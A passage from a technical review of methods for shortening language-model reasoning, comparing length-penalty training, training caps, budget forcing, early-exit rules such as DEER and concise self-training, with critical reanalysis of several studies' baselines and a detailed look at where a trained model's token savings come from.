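where s is the same sigmoid of relative length that Arora and Zanette use and β sets the overall strength. Wrong responses have no length term. If 2 of 16 responses are right, the length term has an eighth of the weight that it has when all 16 are right.

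At nearly the same average token count, DDCA was 3.9 points more accurate than the fixed penalty on both of Peng and colleagues' models. The biggest gains were on GSM8K, at 9 to 10 points, compared with 2 to 3 on AIME 2025. DDCA doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so much of its benefit may come from avoiding the collapse on easy questions, and less from adjusting for difficulty.

The share of correct responses is also an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a question needs. A model may fail a short question because of a trick in the wording, and DDCA would then allow unnecessary length. Conversely, a question that the model always solves counts as easy and gets the full length term, even if solving it requires 10,000 tokens.

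## What the direct comparisons found

### L1 against budget forcing

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with budget forcing at target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. They applied budget forcing to DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model from which they had trained L1. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate on mathematics, a relative gain of 100–150%. These gains imply an accuracy of very roughly 20% for budget forcing and roughly 40% for L1.

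Budget forcing was bound to do badly at these lengths. DeepScaleR normally writes around 5,000 tokens on such problems, so a limit of 512 stops it about a tenth of the way through. Aggarwal and Welleck also tested an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, without long-reasoning training. It averaged 41.0% with 752 tokens per response, compared with 41.2% with 758 tokens for L1-Exact and 46.2% with 720 for L1-Max. It therefore beat budget forcing by about as much as L1-Exact did. The obvious training-free baseline at this length is NoThinking, which scored 22 points higher than capped thinking at about 700 tokens on AMC in the Berkeley tests. Those tests used a much larger model, but if NoThinking helped DeepScaleR as much, most of L1's lead would disappear.

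L1's lead over budget forcing also shrinks at longer lengths. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of length for both methods, but the slope was steeper for budget forcing (0.37) than for L1 (0.24).

The control, which had the 4,000-token cap but no length reward, matched L1-Max and slightly beat L1-Exact, so the length reward added no accuracy at that length. It did let users request other lengths. Whether it improved accuracy at 512 and 1,024 tokens is unclear, because Aggarwal and Welleck forced answers only from the original DeepScaleR. The control was trained under the cap, so it probably writes shorter traces, and a 1,024-token limit would stop it closer to an answer. Forcing answers from the control as well would have separated the effect of the length reward from that of the cap.

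Tarunokusumo and Cunha forced answers from every model they compared. After fine-tuning their small Qwen model on long traces, they gave it reinforcement learning on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The reward was higher for shorter right answers, and unfinished responses lost a point. Under the same thinking limits, the model was on average 9.2 points more accurate on GSM8K than before reinforcement learning, and it used 41.8% fewer tokens. When both versions could write up to 32,000 tokens, they were about equally accurate. Training let the model reach the same accuracy in a shorter response, which budget forcing alone didn't achieve. However, they didn't train a control for correctness alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for much of the gain.

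### A training cap against forced answers

Zavidnyi and colleagues provide the fullest of these comparisons. Their main runs used no length penalty, only a cap well below each model's usual length on AIME, much as in ThinkPrune. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with caps of about 1,000 and 2,000.

This table compares each base model with its trained version when the limit at test time is close to the training cap, which is 4,000 tokens for Qwen and 2,000 for the others. Under ordinary decoding, unfinished responses count as wrong.

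| Model and task | Base, ordinary | Base, forced answers | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |
| Gemma, AIME | 2.8% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Gemma, GPQA-Diamond | 31.0% | 28.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma, LiveCodeBench | 21.5% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| Nemotron, AIME | 26.1% | 30.6% | 35.9% |
| Nemotron, GPQA-Diamond | 14.5% | 43.1% | 20.2% |
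| Nemotron, LiveCodeBench | 22.3% | 33.3% | 23.2% |

Against ordinary decoding, training wins all nine rows. Against forced answers it wins six, and some of the leads shrink enormously. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen's lead falls from 63 points to 7. Forced answers from the untrained Nemotron beat the trained version by 23 points on GPQA-Diamond and 10 on LiveCodeBench. (The base limits include room for the forced answer, which on LiveCodeBench gave the base versions of Qwen and Nemotron 1,024 more tokens than the trained ones. But the trained Nemotron still scored only 27.4% with a 4,096-token limit.)

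The test disadvantages the trained models, because Zavidnyi and colleagues didn't force answers from them when they hit the token limit. On GPQA-Diamond, 72% of the trained Nemotron's responses hit the 2,000-token limit and scored nothing. When the limit interrupted the base model, its forced answers were right about 36% of the time. If forced answers from the trained model were right equally often, its score would rise to about 46%, slightly above the base model's 43.1%. Either model could be forced to answer in deployment, so a comparison under a tight limit should force answers from both.

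Gemma's forced scores outside AIME are also suspect. With a 4,000-token limit, only 0.2% of its ordinary responses on GPQA-Diamond were unfinished, so forcing answers should have changed almost nothing. Yet the forced run averaged 2,880 tokens, compared with 1,640 for the ordinary run, and scored 3 points lower. The two runs must have differed in some other way.

The next table compares each trained model's accuracy and mean token count with the base model's accuracy-token curve under budget forcing. The trained models' figures come from the highest limit tested, which avoids the problem of unfinished responses by letting the models finish. The last two columns are interpolated between the limits that Zavidnyi and colleagues measured.

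| Model and training cap | Task | Trained model | Base at the same mean tokens | Base tokens for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4K | AIME | 48.1% at 4,970 | 11.9% | 15,100 |
| Qwen, 8K | AIME | 53.7% at 6,220 | 15.8% | 16,800 |
| Qwen, 8K | GPQA-Diamond | 76.1% at 4,560 | 61.3% | 9,800 |
| Qwen, 8K | LiveCodeBench | 43.4% at 8,310 | 29.4% | 19,200 |
| Gemma, 1K | AIME | 16.3% at 1,050 | 3.5% | 2,000 |
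| Gemma, 2K | AIME | 20.6% at 1,900 | 15.5% | 2,500 |
| Nemotron, 2K | AIME | 46.3% at 1,970 | 30.8% | 3,800 |

The trained models now lead in every row, although the 5-point lead for Gemma with the 2,000-token cap could easily be noise, since the test had only 60 problems. The base Qwen model needs two to three times as many tokens to match the trained ones, even with its thinking cut at the best point on the curve.

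This baseline applies a single token limit to all questions, and a good early-exit rule might do better. It would need to do much better on AIME, where forced answers from the base Qwen model were right only 21.7% of the time even with a limit of 8,000 tokens per trace. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compresses the reasoning rather than just stopping it sooner, and that looks right for Qwen on AIME.

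Training also uses tokens. The run with the 8,000-token cap sampled up to 76,800 responses, or at most about 630 million tokens. The trained Qwen uses about 10,600 fewer tokens per AIME problem than the base model does when the base model's output is cut to the length that gives the same accuracy. At that rate, it could take up to 59,000 such problems to offset the tokens sampled in training.

### Above the training cap

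On AIME, the trained models beat their bases at low limits but fell behind at the highest. Zavidnyi and colleagues found this in all 18 runs, which covered three models, two training caps per model and three random seeds per cap. Averaged over seeds, the deficit at the highest limit was 30.2 points for Qwen with the 4,000-token cap and 24.6 with the 8,000-token cap, 24.8 and 20.6 for Gemma's two caps, and 25.4 and 13.1 for Nemotron's. The tighter cap produced the larger deficit for each model. Training on varied, automatically generated reasoning problems instead of mathematics produced the same reversal on AIME.

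Results differed on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where Nemotron with the 2,000-token cap scored 4.0 points above its base and the 1,000-token version scored 1.0 point above.

Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by making the trained Qwen think longer. They removed its closing delimiter and answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. This added about 2,600 tokens per response and left AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit unchanged. It raised scores by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. But the base model uses about 22,000 more tokens than the trained one on AIME, so adding 2,600 is a weak test of whether the trained model could still benefit from long reasoning.

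They also varied the training to find out what causes the deficit. These are Qwen's AIME scores, all with the 8,000-token cap except for the two fine-tuned versions, which learned from traces of about 4,000 tokens or less:

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000-token limit | 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary decoding | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Base, forced answers | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Standard training | 50.4% | 56.5% |
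| Training on GSM8K | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Stronger penalty for departing from the base model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Forced answers at the cap during training | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short correct traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on cut traces with correct forced answers | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Versions that gained more at 8,000 tokens usually lost more at 64,000. The harm seems to come from how training treats responses that reach the token limit. On the standard training problems, 79% of the base model's responses exceed 8,000 tokens, compared with 24% on GSM8K, and training on GSM8K did far less harm. Removing GRPO's division by response length, which Liu, Chen and colleagues had criticised, made almost no difference.

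The two fine-tuned versions both learned from correct traces of similar maximum length, but one set of traces ended naturally and the other had been cut. Training on the naturally short traces did no harm, but it brought no gain at 8,000 tokens. Lorup's Concise-9B, made by a related method, did save tokens. Training on the cut traces halved accuracy at the highest limit, presumably because the model learned to stop before it had finished working.

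Forcing answers from the base model beat four of the six trained versions at 8,000 tokens and did not hurt performance at 64,000. As before, the trained versions were tested without forced answers. This matters most for the version trained with them, because its 7.0% result is a poor guide to how it would do under its training conditions. It is therefore premature to conclude that forced answers remove the benefit of training.

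### Early exit against two kinds of training

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, 2026) mainly test a method that trains a model to predict its own confidence, but their baselines also allow a comparison between early exit and training for brevity. They applied DEER to the reasoning traces of Nemotron-Nano-8B, and they trained the same model separately with Arora and Zanette's length penalty and with On-Policy SFT, a form of concise self-training that draws new samples from the model as it changes.

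On AIME 2025, the penalised model scored 41.5% with 9,644 tokens, and DEER scored 39.8% with 9,076. On LiveCodeBench, the penalised model scored 44.5% with 11,346 tokens, and DEER scored 17.4% with 1,731. Neither pair compares the methods at equal token use. Hosseini and colleagues also ran DEER with a stricter confidence threshold of 0.98. On AIME, this scored 41.9% with 9,585 tokens, slightly more accurate than the penalised model with slightly fewer tokens.

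The two DEER settings and the unchanged model give three points on an accuracy-token curve, and random mixes of two settings fill in the points between them. In this table, each DEER column gives the best accuracy such a mix can reach at the trained model's token count, shown in brackets.

| Benchmark | Length penalty | DEER at equal tokens | On-Policy SFT | DEER at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
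| AIME 2025 | 41.5% (9,644) | 41.9% | 39.0% (10,487) | 42.2% |
| GSM8K | 91.0% (1,218) | 91.8% | 91.1% (999) | 90.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.9% (6,738) | 51.7% | 50.3% (6,146) | 50.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.5% (11,346) | 43.1% | 41.8% (11,364) | 43.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 88.4% (3,489) | 88.5% | 89.3% (3,174) | 84.9% |

The length penalty and DEER perform almost equally throughout. On LiveCodeBench, a 27-point gap shrinks to 1.4 because the penalised model used almost as many tokens as the unchanged one. The unchanged model scores 44.2% there with 11,761 tokens, so neither method is worth using for that task. On GSM8K, the penalty made responses slightly longer, and the unchanged model was more accurate.

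On-Policy SFT's one clear win was on HumanEval, where it kept nearly all of the base model's accuracy with 12% fewer tokens. DEER is unsuited to code, and its accuracy there fell to 60.7% even at the stricter threshold.

With Qwen3-4B, On-Policy SFT did better than DEER at equal tokens on all five benchmarks. Its lead was about 7 points on AIME and HumanEval, 4 on GSM8K, and 1 to 2 on the other two. DEER lost 16 points of AIME accuracy with this model even at the 0.98 threshold, which fits the earlier finding that Qwen3 models are overconfident. Requiring the model to produce its own closing delimiter before stopping might have made DEER a stronger baseline. Gemma4-E2B offered little to compare because the penalty saved only 1.8% of tokens on average and On-Policy SFT used slightly more tokens than the base model.

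Several details of the set-up affect these results. Hosseini and colleagues chose the penalised checkpoint by its results on AIME 2025, which favours the penalty on that benchmark. However, the penalty's training run may have gone poorly. On Nemotron, response length and reward collapsed together early in training and took several hundred steps to recover, and the final model used only 15% fewer tokens on AIME. Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used over a third fewer than its base. Choosing DEER's best mix after seeing the test results makes it look slightly better than it would in use. The comparison also omits budget forcing, a plain token limit that might have matched both methods on the science questions.

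### Baselines that score zero

Training has its most lopsided win in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. The paper's method, TokenProbe, marks stretches of a trace as core reasoning if the model gave their tokens relatively high probabilities. It then trains the model with GRPO and discourages the remaining tokens when a response runs too long. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B and the stronger of the two TokenProbe versions, with mean tokens in brackets:

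| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.7% (7,291) | 69.8% (3,951) | 39.8% (6,308) | 36.6% (6,010) |
| TokenProbe | 16.7% (2,195) | 72.0% (1,717) | 44.6% (2,120) | 35.9% (2,060) |
| DEER | 13.3% (2,622) | 50.6% (1,082) | 0.0% (2,040) | 0.0% (1,821) |
| NoThinking | 3.3% (1,626) | 37.8% (738) | 0.0% (1,146) | 0.0% (1,114) |

The paper averages the four columns and reports that DEER and NoThinking collapse to 16.0% and 10.3%. But the zeros are very hard to believe. AMC is easier than AIME, and the base model's scores reflect that, yet DEER solved 13.3% of the AIME problems and none of the AMC ones. The AMC scores in the paper fit a set of 83 problems. If DEER had a 13.3% chance on each, the probability of getting all of them wrong would be

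(1 − 0.133)⁸³ ≈ 0.000007

or about one in 140,000. The same two benchmarks also produced zeros for NoThinking, which works quite differently. The likeliest explanation is that the scoring program failed to find either method's answers on those benchmarks.

Without the zeros, TokenProbe still looks better. On MATH-500, a mix of DEER and the base model would score about 55% at TokenProbe's token count, 17 points below TokenProbe. On AIME, the difference is one problem out of 30. If the scoring program also missed some of DEER's answers on MATH-500, the true lead there is smaller than 17 points.

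The 8,192-token limit on responses also handicapped the base models. The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so many of its responses must have reached the limit. The paper acknowledges that shorter reasoning makes a response more likely to finish in time, so some of the trained model's gain, from 61.9% to 68.3% on average for one version, may come from finishing more responses. Forcing the untrained model to answer when it reaches the limit would show how much.

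A similar problem affects the paper's claim that a trained Qwen3-8B beats Gemini 3.1 Pro at a matched budget, by 62.7% to 54.4%. Two other large models in the comparison, Kimi-K2 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and scored 0.0%, as would happen if every response were cut off at 2,048 tokens. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens on AIME, so it probably had the same limit, while the TokenProbe models could use 8,192. The larger models probably lost marks on truncated responses, especially on AIME, so the result doesn't show that the small model reasons better with the same number of tokens.

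The paper includes one valuable control, ordinary GRPO without the token-level terms, which gave Qwen3-0.6B an average accuracy of 42.3% with 4,461 tokens. The TokenProbe version reached the same accuracy with 2,023 tokens, so adding the token-level terms cut token use by more than half compared with reinforcement learning alone. It is unknown whether cutting off the control's thinking at about 2,000 tokens would have done as well.

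### The vote that these studies leave out

None of these five studies uses a majority vote over short samples from the untrained model as a baseline. For some tasks, though, their results are enough to put a limit on what such a vote could achieve.

A vote can only be right if at least one of its samples is right, and the chance of that is at most the number of samples times the accuracy of one. The Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token cap scored 53.7% on AIME with 6,220 tokens. For about the same cost, the base model could produce three traces cut at 2,000 tokens. Forced answers from this model were right 9.4% of the time at 4,000 tokens and are unlikely to be better at 2,000. A vote over the three would then score at most

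3 × 9.4% = 28.2%

which is about half the trained model's accuracy.

The same argument doesn't rule out a vote over NoThinking responses, since a short written solution can be much more accurate than a trace stopped after the same number of tokens. It also gives no useful limit on GPQA-Diamond, where forced answers are right 60% of the time and the upper bound exceeds 100%. Voting over short samples on that benchmark could plausibly narrow the trained model's lead.

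At higher budgets, one long response from the base model uses about as many tokens as four from the trained Qwen. With a forced answer at the 64,000-token limit, the base model scores 79.4% on AIME. Zavidnyi and colleagues don't report the trained model's score with a vote over four responses, so the size of its deficit at equal total tokens is unknown.

### Results and fairness compared

| Comparison | Result | Fairness of the test |
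|---|---|---|
| L1 against budget forcing, mathematics at 512 and 1,024 tokens (Aggarwal and Welleck) | L1 wins by 20–25 points | Correct base model, but NoThinking would be a stronger baseline at this length, and the control had no forced answers |
| Reinforcement learning with a length reward, GSM8K under thinking limits (Tarunokusumo and Cunha) | Training wins by 9.2 points | Forced answers for both models, but no control trained for correctness alone |
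| Training cap against budget forcing, Qwen3.5-4B at equal mean tokens (Zavidnyi and colleagues) | Training wins by 14–38 points | The best test here, though it uses one limit for all questions and a single training run outside AIME |
| The same, Gemma and Nemotron on AIME | Training wins by 5–16 points | As above, but the smallest lead is within noise |
| The same, Nemotron on science and code under a 2,000-token training cap and a tight test limit | Forced answers win by 10–23 points | Unfair to training, because only the base model had forced answers |
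| The same, AIME at the highest limit | The base model wins by 13–30 points | Unequal tokens, with no vote over the trained model's shorter responses |
| Length penalty against DEER, Nemotron-Nano-8B (Hosseini and colleagues) | Roughly level at equal tokens | Penalised checkpoint chosen on a test benchmark after an unstable training run |
| On-Policy SFT against DEER, two models (Hosseini and colleagues) | Mostly level on Nemotron, training ahead on Qwen3-4B | Only two DEER thresholds, both apparently too low for Qwen3 |
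| TokenProbe against DEER and NoThinking, Qwen3-0.6B (*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*) | Training wins by 26–32 points on average | Unreliable, because both baselines have implausible zeros on two of four benchmarks |

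## Did training teach more than stopping early? One model measured in full

Accuracy and token counts can't show whether a trained model stops at better moments or reasons better. Lorup forced answers throughout the traces of Concise-9B and its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, to see which part of the reasoning had become shorter. He made Concise-9B by concise self-training, without a length penalty, so his findings apply to penalised models only if the two kinds of training teach similar things.

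### The recipe

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had already applied the idea to models without a thinking block. Lorup ran two rounds of it on a reasoning model, each with about 3,000 problems drawn from school and competition mathematics, general knowledge and science:

1. The current model answers each problem four times, with up to about 8,000 tokens per sample.
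2. It then makes two "synthesis passes", in which it reads the four samples and derives the answer again.
3. A program keeps the two shortest samples that are correct and ended on their own, along with some of the correct synthesis passes.
4. One pass of fine-tuning on the kept text updates all the weights that handle language.

Choosing short samples makes some sense for this model, because when only one of two traces on the same hard problem was correct, it was the shorter one 60% of the time.

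Any gain in directness might come from the synthesis passes, which supplied 9% of the 8,920 training targets. A model that has just been shown four attempts can go straight to the approach that worked, and Lorup didn't train a version without these passes. He also reports no control trained on correct samples of ordinary length, so the effect of choosing short samples can't be separated from the effect of extra training on correct ones. He is the study's only author and ran each round once.

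### The saving, and the same saving at equal tokens

Both models answered 8,983 problems and were forced to answer if they reached the limit of 32K thinking tokens. Lorup had removed problems that overlapped with the training data. He calls the first three rows the hard set. The confirmation set mixes mathematics, science, logic puzzles, general knowledge and short programs.

| Problems | Number | Base accuracy | Concise-9B accuracy | Base tokens | Concise-9B tokens |
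|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 279 | 68.1% | 69.2% | 26,900 | 21,400 |
| Hard problems from MATH | 397 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 11,800 | 7,600 |
| SuperGPQA | 600 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 15,600 | 9,800 |
| Confirmation set | 2,275 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 11,500 | 7,700 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5,432 | 82.9% | 82.6% | 10,300 | 6,600 |
| All | 8,983 | 82.2% | 82.0% | 11,600 | 7,600 |

Concise-9B used 0.66 times as many tokens, and its accuracy was equivalent within one point. The reduction was smallest in competition mathematics, where both models' reasoning often reaches the limit.

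Lorup gives the base model's accuracy at several limits but not its mean token use at each, though his counts of trace lengths allow an estimate. On the hard set, a 16K limit would bring the base model down to roughly 11,000 thinking tokens, and it scores 67.6% at that limit. Concise-9B scores 72.9% with 10,750, a lead of about 5 points. On the confirmation set, the base model scores 83.4% with a 12K limit, at which it would use around 8,000 thinking tokens. Concise-9B scores 85.5% with 6,800.

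So training clearly beats a fixed limit here, but a model could do that just by choosing its stopping points well.

### Finding the slack

Lorup forced an answer after every 2,048 thinking tokens, up to 1,024 tokens before the end of the trace. The answer counts as settled at the first of these points where the forced answer and all later ones match the trace's final answer. Two answers match if both are right or if both are the same wrong answer. The thinking tokens after the settling point are called slack.

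Take an invented trace with 11,000 thinking tokens and a final answer of 18:

| Thinking tokens so far | Forced answer |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 12 |
| 4,096 | 15 |
| 6,144 | 18 |
| 8,192 | 18 |

The answer counts as settled at 6,144 tokens, which leaves 4,856 tokens of slack, or 44% of the trace. If the third forced answer had been 15, the settling point would have been 8,192. If the last forced answer had been anything but 18, the trace would have had no slack.

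Measured this way, well over half of the base model's thinking was slack:

| Set and model | Thinking tokens | Before the answer settles | Slack | Share that is slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, base | 16,057 | 7,379 | 8,677 | 54% |
| Hard set, Concise-9B | 10,753 | 6,349 | 4,403 | 41% |
| Confirmation set, base | 10,729 | 3,880 | 6,849 | 64% |
| Confirmation set, Concise-9B | 6,814 | 3,521 | 3,293 | 48% |

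Half of the base model's traces had settled on their final answer within the first 36% of their thinking. Traces that ended with a wrong answer also settled early, and 59% of their thinking was slack on both sets, so the model used many tokens checking mistakes without correcting them.

Reading the traces would not reveal most of this. Lorup also searched for places where the model states its answer outright, as in "the answer is". Only 8–10% of the base model's thinking on these sets came after the first such statement that it didn't later change. If asked, the model would give its final answer long before it writes that answer as a conclusion, but it may not have worked the answer out by then. On a multiple-choice question, an early guess that later reasoning happens to confirm counts as settled from when the model made it.

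Lorup argues that his wide spacing makes the measured slack smaller than the true figure, because an answer can settle up to 2,047 tokens before the next check. But wide spacing also misses brief changes of answer between checks, which can make the measured slack larger. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence and found that such flips are common. In Qwen3-8B on numerical questions, 46% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer, and smoothing out the flips raised that to 60%. Lorup's figures could therefore be too high or too low, but they are in a similar range to the 32–67% that Datta and colleagues report on three harder benchmarks.

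### Where the saved tokens came from

Over the hard and confirmation sets together, Concise-9B thinks for 4,414 fewer tokens per problem than its base model. Slack fell from 7,506 tokens to 3,692, and the thinking before the answer settles fell from 5,137 to 4,538. The share of the saving that came from slack is

3,814 / 4,414 = 86%

Slack made up 59% of the base model's thinking, so it would have accounted for 59% of the reduction if training had shortened every part of the trace in proportion. It actually accounted for 86%, which means training removed slack selectively. The other 14% came from reasoning before the answer settled, which became 12% shorter.

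The spacing of the checks affects the two models differently. A trace under 3,072 tokens has no forced answers, so it counts as having no slack. Concise-9B has about twice as many such traces as the other model. But when Lorup kept only the problems where both traces were longer than 4,096 tokens and ended naturally, the share from slack rose to 93%.

### Why a simple stopping rule missed it

If nearly all of the saving comes from cutting text after the answer has settled, a good stopping rule on the base model should achieve it too. Lorup tested Liu and Wang's agreement rule with his own wider spacing, stopping after three matching answers in a row, or two in a looser version. As an upper limit, he also calculated the result of stopping every trace exactly where its answer settled. The changes below are relative to the base model's full traces, and the token counts include the forced answers.

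| Method | Hard set, accuracy | Hard set, tokens | Confirmation set, accuracy | Confirmation set, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop where the answer settles | no change | 0.44× | no change | 0.35× |
| Stop after three agree | −9.2 points | 0.45× | −2.4 points | 0.56× |
| Stop after two agree | −13.7 points | 0.30× | −4.5 points | 0.40× |
| Concise-9B, full traces | −0.3 points | 0.69× | no change | 0.67× |

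On the hard set, stopping after three agreeing answers uses almost exactly as many tokens as stopping at the right moment, but it spends them on the wrong traces. Once an answer has settled, the rule has to wait at least another 4,096 tokens for two confirmations. Meanwhile it stops other traces on a provisional answer that the model would have revised. (The wide spacing still makes it much less hasty than in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, where a version that checks far more often saved 82–91% of the tokens on three models and lost 23 to 59 points.)

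The rule and Concise-9B use different numbers of tokens in these rows. Applying the rule to a random 56% of the hard problems, and letting the other traces finish, would bring the base model down to 0.69 times its usual tokens. The loss would then be 5.2 points, about the same as with a fixed limit. On the confirmation set, the same calculation gives a loss of 1.8 points. Training still does better in both cases, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

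Agreement is also a weak signal to test. Mo and colleagues found that DEER, which relies on confidence, lost 5 to 6 fewer points than the best agreement rule at equal savings. With that advantage, a rule might nearly match Concise-9B on the hard set. DEER lost 8 points on this base model in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, but its threshold was untuned. Lorup concludes that training is the more practical way to remove slack, but his results support this only against agreement rules.

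### What a model gains by learning only to stop

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained the stopping decision and tried to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. They used the same definition of a settled answer. Training made the closing delimiter more likely at points in finished traces where the answer had settled, and less likely at earlier points. A separate penalty kept the model's other predictions close to those of the base model, Qwen3-4B.

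On MATH-500, this model used 40% fewer tokens (2,904 instead of 4,829), and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. The base model with its thinking cut at 4,096 tokens got 87.7% with slightly more tokens, 3,115. Better stopping alone was enough to beat a fixed limit by 7 points, which is more than Concise-9B's lead on the hard set. Concise-9B's lead over a fixed limit is therefore not evidence that it reasons better.

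Brown and colleagues also show that the model had learned to adjust its stopping probability to the individual trace. They compared pairs of traces cut at the same length, where both had the right answer so far but only one would keep it. In about 70% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher stopping probability to the trace that would keep its answer, while the base model did no better than chance.

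DEER, a training-free rule, came close to this result. It scored 94.8% with 3,153 tokens, including trial answers, compared with 94.4% and 2,904 tokens for the trained model under the same scoring. On easier mathematics, a developer would gain little accuracy by training this model to stop early instead of running DEER.

### Reading the base model at the trained model's lengths

To find out whether Concise-9B had learned anything besides stopping sooner, Lorup compared it with its base model at the same length on each of the 1,276 hard problems. If Concise-9B stopped after 7,000 thinking tokens on a problem, he took the answer the base model gave when forced to answer after 7,000 tokens of its own thinking, or its final answer if it had already finished. He reasoned that a model that had only learned to stop sooner would do about as well as its base model at those lengths.

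The base model gets 934 problems right when it is left to finish, and 866 when its answers are read at Concise-9B's lengths. Concise-9B gets 930 right, which is 64 more than the 866 predicted from stopping early (95% interval 36 to 92).

Part of the gap has nothing to do with training. Concise-9B's answers mostly come at a natural end, while many of the base model's come from an interruption, and a natural ending tends to be better than a forced answer at the same length. To measure this, Lorup repeated the test with three further traces per problem from the base model itself:

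| Traces tested | Problems | Right | First base trace, read at the same lengths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise-9B | 1,276 | 930 | 866 | +64 |
| Base model, second trace | 1,266 | 922 | 905 | +17 |
| Base model, third trace | 1,264 | 929 | 897 | +32 |
| Base model, fourth trace | 1,270 | 912 | 903 | +9 |

The base model solves an average of 19 more problems than its own prediction, so Concise-9B's remaining advantage is 64 − 19 = 45 problems (interval 17 to 73), or 3.5 points. Lorup concludes that Concise-9B reaches answers at lengths where the base model has not yet reached them.

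The test does rule out the explanation that Concise-9B's advantage comes from spending fewer tokens on easy questions and more on hard ones. The base model was read at the same length as Concise-9B on each question and scored only 67.9%.

Lorup's test doesn't rule out better stopping within each question, though. Suppose that on some question the base model settles on the right answer after 4,000 tokens in half of its traces and after 8,000 in the other half, but every trace runs to 14,000. A model that has learned only to stop once its answer settles would end half of its traces at 4,000 and half at 8,000, and always be right. Lorup's test compares each stopped trace with the answer from a different base-model trace at the same length. In one case out of four, the stopped trace ends at 4,000 and the other trace needs 8,000, so the other trace's answer is wrong. The trained model would show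 a 25-point advantage even though it reasons no faster than the base model.

The three further traces wouldn't correct for this, because they run to 14,000 tokens and the first trace's answer has always settled by then, leaving no gap to subtract. A better control would stop each further trace where its own answer settled and read the first trace at those lengths. If this gave a difference of 64 or more, stopping alone could explain Concise-9B's result. Lorup has already collected the forced answers needed for this control.

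### Fixed limits as a cleaner test

Comparing the two models at the same fixed limit avoids the problem. If Concise-9B had only learned to stop when its answer settles, the base model's forced answer at any later limit would be just as good, so the two should have the same accuracy at every limit. Concise-9B was slightly more accurate at the middle limits. On the hard set, it led by 27 problems at 8K (95% interval 1 to 53), 28 at 12K (3 to 53) and 25 at 16K (0 to 50). On the confirmation set, it led by 21 to 23 problems at these limits, with intervals that include or touch zero.

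This suggests that Concise-9B reaches some answers sooner, but the effect is about 2 points on hard problems and 1 point on the rest. Some of that effect must come from traces ending naturally, because more of Concise-9B's traces have finished by then. At 4K, the difference on the hard set was 14 problems in the other direction, which is well within noise.

The 12% reduction in thinking before the answer settles supports the same conclusion, but it too has two possible causes. Concise-9B may reach its answer in fewer tokens, or it may sometimes stop on an answer that the base model would have later changed, which also makes the settling point earlier.

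On this evidence, Concise-9B mostly learned when to stop. It probably also reasons a little faster, but by less than the difference measured on the 45 problems.

### Voting with both models

Lorup compared votes on a separate suite of 498 problems from GPQA-Diamond, MATH and MMLU, with up to 64K tokens per trace. Escalation draws two traces and accepts their answer if both finish and agree. Otherwise, it draws two more and takes a vote.

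| Method | Base accuracy | Base tokens | Concise-9B accuracy | Concise-9B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 86.5% | 16,000 | 85.9% | 9,800 |
| Vote over two | 86.4% | 31,400 | 87.0% | 19,400 |
| Vote over three | 87.9% | 47,800 | 88.0% | 29,300 |
| Vote over four | 88.3% | 63,800 | 87.9% | 39,100 |
| Escalation | 88.4% | 38,700 | 87.9% | 23,300 |
| At least one of four right | 91.9% | 63,800 | 92.0% | 39,100 |

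Concise-9B uses about 40% fewer tokens with every method, at nearly the same accuracy. The pass@4 results in the last row show no sign that training reduced the range of problems the model can solve within four attempts.

Concise-9B's lead is small at equal total tokens, because extra tokens add little accuracy on this suite. A random mix of single traces and escalation would give the base model about 87.1% with the tokens Concise-9B uses to reach 87.9%, a difference of four problems. At around 39,000 tokens each, the base model with escalation scores half a point higher than a vote over four Concise-9B traces. All of these votes use full-length traces, so they don't show how a vote over tightly capped traces would perform.

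The base model's slack also makes it possible to vote with fewer tokens. Under a rule that Lorup calls self-agreement, the model keeps a trace's answer if the trace finished naturally and its last two forced answers match the final one. Otherwise the model draws a second trace, and a third if the first two disagree. On the hard set, this raised the base model from 954 correct answers to 975, with 30% more tokens than a single trace. A vote over three traces got 984 correct with three times the tokens. Self-agreement needs no training, and it works better than stopping on agreement because it never interrupts the first trace.

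### What Concise-9B lost on long problems

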